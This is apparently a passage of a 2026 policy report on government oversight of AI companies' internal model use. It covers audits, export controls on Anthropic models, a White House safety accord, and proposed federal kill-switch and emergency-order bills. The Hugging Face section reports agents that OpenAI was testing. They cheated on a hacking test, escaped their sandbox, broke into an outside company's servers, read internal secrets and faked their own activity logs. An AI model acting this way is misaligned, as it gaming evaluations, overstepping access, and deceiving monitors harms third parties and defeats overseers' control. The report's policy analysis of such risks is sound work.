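The state can verify only one of the eight statements, the one about a public document. An auditor could check most of the others, though some would be difficult. To check the computing figure, the auditor would need to account for all the company's processors, including any it had left out of its records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes a similar point about limits on AI research, which a company could evade by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody was effectively monitoring. The paper proposes that third-party auditors regularly verify how companies divide their computing between AI research, safety work and outside customers.

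The monitor's result is also less reassuring than it looks, even if Example Labs reported it honestly, because 100 attempts is a small sample. A monitor that catches 88 percent of sabotage would catch 92 or more out of 100 attempts about one time in seven, so Coder's monitor could easily fall below the company's own limit of 90 percent. An auditor could plant another thousand attempts and get a much better estimate. California's office can read the company's promise to stop at 90 percent, but it has to rely on Example Labs to run enough tests to find out whether the company should stop.

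## Federal control of model releases in 2026 and the voluntary accord

In the summer of 2026, the US government came close to deciding when AI companies could release their most powerful models. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own at the government's request until officials cleared it. Neither step did much to restrict how companies used models internally. In September the administration addressed companies' internal safety controls, but through a voluntary agreement.

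### From Mythos to the June executive order

The change began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find weaknesses in the world's software. Anthropic had held the model back by choice. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as arguing that no single company should have that discretion and that the government should conduct a review "with real teeth" before release.

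The administration started with voluntary arrangements. On 5 May it announced that several leading developers would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). President Trump planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but called off the event, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) linked the cancellation to calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

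That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

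- ask whether a model under development met the threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The order also stated that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. EY thought mandatory preclearance would probably need an act of Congress, except when the government was buying AI for its own use.

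Under the framework, the government would have learned little about internal use. If it had existed when Anthropic built Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days of access, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 30 days before the company gave it to its partners on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had already been using it for 12 days by then. If a company never planned to release a model to anyone, the 30-day period would never start. The company could still ask the NSA to assess the model, but would not have to.

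The threshold also depended only on hacking ability. A model that excelled at designing training experiments but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, however much AI research the company used it for. President Biden's 2023 order, which required reports on training plans, had been better suited to finding internal models. Senator Mark Warner, who welcomed the new policy, complained that the administration was belatedly redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

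### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that anyone could use, while Mythos was mostly restricted to vetted organisations. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to block both models for all foreign nationals in every country. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which cites a Reuters report on the letter, the reason was a fear that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

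Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day, presumably because it could not readily tell which customers were foreign. The company disagreed with the order. It understood the government's concern to be about "jailbreaks", or ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and described the weaknesses at issue as minor and common to other models. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research behind the order told Fortune (2026) that the research was not geared towards offensive purposes. The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

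Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. It had never before used one to cover every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

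If this was the legal basis, the order was literally a licensing requirement, since Anthropic would have needed a licence before a foreigner could use either model. But it was quite different from the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023, because the government imposed it after release, on one company, and published no standard for other companies to meet.

### What the controls meant for Anthropic's staff

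The order restricted internal use because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a company statement quoted by DW, the ban covered foreigners inside or outside the country, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export, so the government did not need a new legal theory to restrict use within the company.

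But the restriction depended on who was using the model, not on what the model was doing. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco would have lost access to Mythos 5, while an American colleague could presumably have kept using it to write training code. The company could have run as many agents as before, with the same access to its systems, as long as only Americans directed them. The restriction might make it harder for a foreign government to place a spy at the company, but it would do nothing to stop a model from sabotaging its successor's training data or an American from stealing the weights.

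The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised developers to consider whether they needed internal controls that check users' nationality. Such controls might seriously burden a company with many foreign researchers, but the government would learn nothing from them about whether a model was safe to use.

The episode shows that the federal government can use existing laws to intervene inside an AI company within a day, but officials first have to know there is a problem. In June they acted on research into models that Anthropic had just released. Outsiders can't look for jailbreaks in a model that only a company's staff can use, so the department might never have learned of a similar flaw in an internal model.

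Anthropic did not object to government intervention in principle. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block "unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who the partners were. Altman called the restriction "bad news" online, because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

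By OpenAI's account, the request concerned only its customers. The company's own staff could presumably use GPT-5.6 before the limited launch and throughout the 12 days between the launch and the clearance.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a White House meeting that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, meant to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. The framework may address internal use, though the June order did not ask for that, and any such rule would be of little use to outsiders trying to hold participants to it, because only participants can read it.

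### Whether this amounted to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the government was now licensing AI models in all but name. It acknowledged that no single step created a licence, but said that together the steps let officials decide what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the company could release it to the public.

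The think tank's argument depends heavily on the order of events. On 2 June the administration promised that participation would be voluntary. Ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI knew this when officials asked it to limit its own launch two weeks after that. The think tank therefore regards the export controls as an implicit threat behind every later request. It also objects that Congress authorised none of this and that the secrecy invites political favouritism.

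The administration said it had only offered companies a way to cooperate. In a post about the June order, the White House wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and warned that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models and trusted partners would be chosen. If a company can't predict whether its model will qualify, it will have trouble judging the consequences of refusing to take part.

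For GPT-5.6, the think tank's description seems right in practice. OpenAI wanted to launch, but the government asked it to hold back, and OpenAI delayed the broad launch until officials agreed. No published rule required this, however, so OpenAI might have been able to refuse without breaking the law.

The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker. Anthropic released Fable 5 without the government stopping it, and the Commerce Department stepped in three days later. This suggests companies did not yet need permission to release a model in early June. Government review before release may have become more settled afterwards, as OpenAI also took its Astra model through a voluntary one.

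Even by the think tank's account, the government was controlling release. The standards, early access and timing all concerned use by people outside the company. A developer that disliked the process could keep its model in-house, use it to build a better one, and avoid most of the government's leverage for as long as it could do without the revenue from a release. Controlling only release could give companies a reason to rely more on internal use, where the government sees less.

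The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wanted Congress to consider giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

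Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table combines the promises with the dates Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
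| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking | Empower a team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
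| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more of what happens inside companies than the June order did. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes text that commits companies to monitor models "during training and deployment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord therefore applies to models still in training, one of the stages OpenAI had asked California to add to SB 53 a month earlier.

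The accord is less clear about the time between training and release. An agent might finish training in March, work for a company's engineers until June and then go on sale. If "deployment" means release, as it does in California's law, the promise to monitor the agent's capabilities and alignment would lapse for those three months. That reading would make little sense, since the accord was a response to failures inside companies. The promise to stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways is not limited to any stage, so it should cover those months too.

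The listed areas also leave out the use of AI to build better AI. A company that monitors alignment would presumably catch some of the dangers, such as an agent that tampers with training data. But it could hand most of its research to its models without telling anyone and still comply fully with the accord.

### What the government receives and what follows a breach

Under the accord, the findings go to the company's directors. The signatories did not promise to publish their test results, incident records or audit reports, or to send them to the government. The only documents they have agreed to announce are the roadmaps due by the end of December. Officials can ask questions at meetings such as the one on 3 December, but the accord does not require companies to answer. The state office that receives California's quarterly summaries is entitled to more information than the White House,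 although those summaries are hard to verify.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The government could not use it to make a company stop using a model, even if an auditor found that none of the controls worked. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might be liable under ordinary consumer-protection law.

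State law offers a firmer way to hold companies to the accord. If a company wrote its promises under the accord into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking them. The accord does not call for companies to do this.

### Criticism and defence of the accord

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The vice president also spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

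This approach has some advantages. The companies accepted outside audits immediately, while Congress might have taken years to require them. The accord also covers six companies at once and leaves room to write the same steps into law later. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks also supported the accord but treated it more like a finished job.

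The most specific criticism, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or choose a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the text. Illinois, by comparison, will bar financial interests between developers and their auditors and let state officials demand the full report.

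As with the Illinois audits, how useful an audit is for overseeing internal use depends on its scope. An auditor that tested only a public chatbot would tell the company's directors nothing about the agents rewriting its training code. To examine those agents, the auditor would need the company's agreement to share internal logs and allow tests of the monitoring system.

### The December deadlines

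Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that met the companies on 3 December, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also attended. The administration is therefore following up on the accord, though the pledges remain voluntary.

The deadlines mostly cover preparation. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire them by 31 December but do not need minimum standards for their controls until 31 January, so an auditor could start a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each company decides how demanding its own are. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January to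 review compliance. By then, a committee may be able to confirm that its company has a team, an auditor and standards, but it is unlikely to have the auditor's findings on whether the controls work.

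## The Hugging Face incident and bills to let government stop internal use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in-house broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, without any employee telling them to. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law covering only releases would not have applied to it. The failure happened in testing rather than everyday internal use, but it gave new urgency to bills that would let the federal government order a company to stop using a model internally.

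### From the first warning to the disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so the results would show the models' full ability. It had also confined the agents to sandboxes, isolated computing environments without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part in the attack.

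The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the company's network. Once they reached the internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also attacked OpenAI, where they were able to read 956 secrets stored in internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

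The table shows who knew what as the incident developed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut the service down | OpenAI's incident responders |
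| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected an alert from the day before to the attack, and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

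OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in. The leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's models were carrying it out.

It is less clear when governments found out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no date for those contacts.

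OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the models' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Most public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

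### What OpenAI changed, and what other companies disclosed

OpenAI responded without a government order. It stopped the test on 20 July and cut the research environment's network access. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it, and it later locked the weights in restricted storage. It also delayed its most advanced training runs. For the longer term, it promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter control of model weights, a more centralised incident response, and much more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning.

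Some of the protection already existed, but only for customers. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The automatic reviewer on its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Stix and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that companies might protect internal models less well than public ones. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave the safeguards off, since a hacking test with them on would have measured something else, but it did not contain the models well enough to make up for their absence.

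Other cases soon came to light. On 20 July, OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company added that its models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter a few accounts on other services (OpenAI 2026). Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The companies' disclosures were voluntary, so they don't show how many similar incidents remain undisclosed.

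### Whether California's law required a report

The hack injured nobody and did limited damage, so SB 53 required a report only if the hack met the law's test for deception. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The legal position is closer than that answer implies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the deception test element by element in July:

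1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation strengthened the case, since it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
2. **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on another company. This element is arguably met. KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad.
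3. **It demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the harm was so far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder to dismiss, but a general warning about AI agents is not the same as evidence that this event raised the risk of a catastrophe.

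OpenAI probably did not have to report the hack under SB 53. A duty to report it would also have made little difference to the timing, because a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A report on the events of May or June would have been much more useful, but the case that SB 53 required one is even weaker, because no outside company was then known to have been harmed.

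Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. Its ban on dangerous use probably would not have applied, since it exempted reasonable evaluation. But the bill also required safeguards before training, yearly audits and the reporting of safety incidents within 72 hours, any of which might have revealed the problem sooner. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

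### Reports and audits under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal response is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It builds on SB 53 by adding outside checks, more powerful regulators and emergency orders. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system.

The bill places developers in three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

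- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold that California uses. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases a model.
- A **large** frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly audit and send the government summaries of internal-use risk.
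- A **very large** frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that period. It must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously.

The bill would close several of SB 53's gaps on internal use. A framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all, not just whether to use it "extensively". The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with vague promises alone. Summaries would still be due every three months, but a company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to change that schedule. The Under Secretary would also have to review each summary. If a company redacted its published framework, it would have to send the government the full text.

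The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the auditor would get access to internal records, staff and systems. The licensed organisations would also judge whether the framework was good enough. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test the bill expressly applies to internal use. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A company that received a bad assessment could keep using the model, but it would have to explain its response within weeks, and the assessor would then say whether it thought the response was adequate.

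Under the bill, a large developer must file a registration form and pay a fee every year to develop or operate a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the bill does not require one for the models themselves. The form covers only matters such as ownership, offices and contact details, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

The incident rules are the clearest improvement on state law. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it reasonably believed it had lost control of a model or someone had accessed the model's weights without permission. The rule would apply even if nobody had been hurt, and it would cover incidents during testing. If it had been in force in July 2026, and OpenAI had recognised its discovery on 5 July as a loss of control, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging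 Face began. OpenAI might have argued that it was still in control because it had shut down the affected service. The bill does not define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would need to clarify the term.

In return for these federal duties, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The list of barred duties does not mention shutdown orders, so California could perhaps still adopt the emergency power that Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

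### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Of the four proposals discussed here, it is the only one known to name all three. To do so, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The threshold for catastrophe is the same as California's.

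An order can shut a model down completely or only restrict its use. For example, it could bar the model from working on training code while letting staff use it to summarise meetings, or allow its use only with certain safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies and later models trained substantially on the banned model's outputs. Without this rule, a company could have the banned model's successor carry on with the same internal work.

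The standard of proof rises as the process continues. To issue a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order, but the bill does not define that phrase.

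Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requested one that day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

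During the provisional stage, a company could go to court only with a constitutional claim. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The judges could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and it would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for about six weeks before a judge assessed the evidence.

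Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary might not have been able to use this power against OpenAI on 5 July. The agents had taken over an internal service, but nobody had yet shown that they might cause a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI might also have argued that a test is neither development nor internal use, because other parts of the bill list "evaluation" separately from "development". That argument seems weak for a model still in the laboratory, but the sponsors could easily prevent it by adding testing to the activities the power covers. The reporting rule would have helped more than the emergency power, because an official who knew about the problem could at least have asked OpenAI why it planned to resume its tests.

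The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June would be unenforceable if it relied on that ground. The government might still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

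### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

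The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

1. A model resists or interferes with a lawful shutdown.
2. Unintended conduct by a model kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
4. A model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend.

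Three of the four require no harm. An internal coding agent that hid a skipped safety check from its monitor would count, though the Secretary of Homeland Security's response would have to be proportionate. The FRONTIER Act would not allow an emergency order over such a minor event, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anything had gone wrong, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident.

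The bill is much less certain to cover internal use. It applies to companies that make a costly AI system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from "such technology". OpenAI clearly qualifies because of its public models, but it is unclear whether the bill would then cover everything OpenAI runs or only the models it sells. On the narrower reading, it would not cover the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. The department could update the definitions by rule, and it would have to consider models' national-security abilities when it does so.

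The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which is what OpenAI was doing. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since nobody had designed the test to include an attack on Hugging Face. But a bill about rogue AI should not depend on that argument. The sponsors may not have had this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion, because the text dates from 13 July, before either company had announced the hack. Lieu has since cited the summer's hacks as a reason to pass the bill this year (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

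A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Homeland Security would have to verify compliance, by on-site inspection if necessary. Verification would matter for an internal model because no customer would notice if the company kept running it.

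### The Senate's draft and Anthropic's

In September, three senators were negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

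The reported power to block models covers only their release. Unless the final text goes further, a company could keep using a blocked model internally, including to build the next one. The duty of care might apply to internal models, but it would probably matter only after something had gone wrong. The senators had not yet published a text, so these details could change.

Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico obtained a copy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model's "release or use" if the model poses an imminent risk of harm above California's threshold for catastrophe. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. "Use" probably includes a company's own use, since the policy framework behind the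 draft, Anthropic (2026), lists use separately from deployment.

The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the government would first have to persuade a judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the decision would rest with a judge in Washington, DC. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, which the FRONTIER Act also requires for its yearly audits.

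The table compares the four proposals.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Reach over internal use | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Internal use and development | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court once an order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Unclear for models that a company does not sell | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court |
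| Senate draft, as reported | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government; the extent of its power is unsettled | None reported; the blocking power covers release | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | An imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the government's request | Probably, through the word "use" | The judge examines the evidence before blocking the model |

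### Objections to the proposals

Anthropic's draft received the harshest criticism, partly because the company had called in June for governments to have authority to block dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The second claim is plausible, because the Commerce Department did not need a judge when it acted against Anthropic in June. But the department's export order did not cover the company's American employees.

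Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June. After the backlash, the company agreed to revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). There is a reasonable case for involving a judge early. An official may misread technical evidence, as Anthropic believes happened in June, and a wrongful shutdown could be very expensive. Courts can also issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency. But the government would have to gather convincing evidence about a model that only the company could examine, and the company would benefit from any delay. One compromise, which neither House bill includes, would let the Secretary act immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

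In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object more broadly to kill-switch proposals. They consider it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The two House bills each name a decision-maker, though not the same one, and the FRONTIER Act is fairly precise about what an order can cover. It is harder to settle when an order would be justified, because experts could easily disagree about whether a risk of $1 billion in damage is "impending", particularly for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, before making a final finding, to apply any relevant assessment methods the department has published, but it does not require the department to publish any.

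An official might also use a shutdown power to punish a company for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and lift an order once the danger has passed. But the Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might not learn of one for six weeks. Lieu and Moran's bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and sets no fixed end date for the shutdown.

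Supporters think the lack of such a power is the greater danger. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Moran presented the bill as compatible with progress, saying AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

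### Where the bills stand

None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. Semafor had described the Senate negotiators' bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold.

The bills can still pass after the November elections, because the Congress that received them sits until 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both houses by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each have a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, which may make them easier to revive whichever party controls a chamber.

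## Why governments, developers and safety groups settled on disclosure

No bill that would let an American government stop internal AI use has become law, so the binding rules are still mostly duties to report. Supporters of those duties had different reasons. California's government wanted evidence before it wrote stricter rules. Anthropic wanted a law that left companies free to choose their safety methods. Most safety groups wanted more than disclosure and seem to have accepted it as a start.

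### California's case for gathering evidence first

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 made the case for gathering evidence first. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorsed no particular bill. They started from a problem that an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". A rule based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before the government has prepared.

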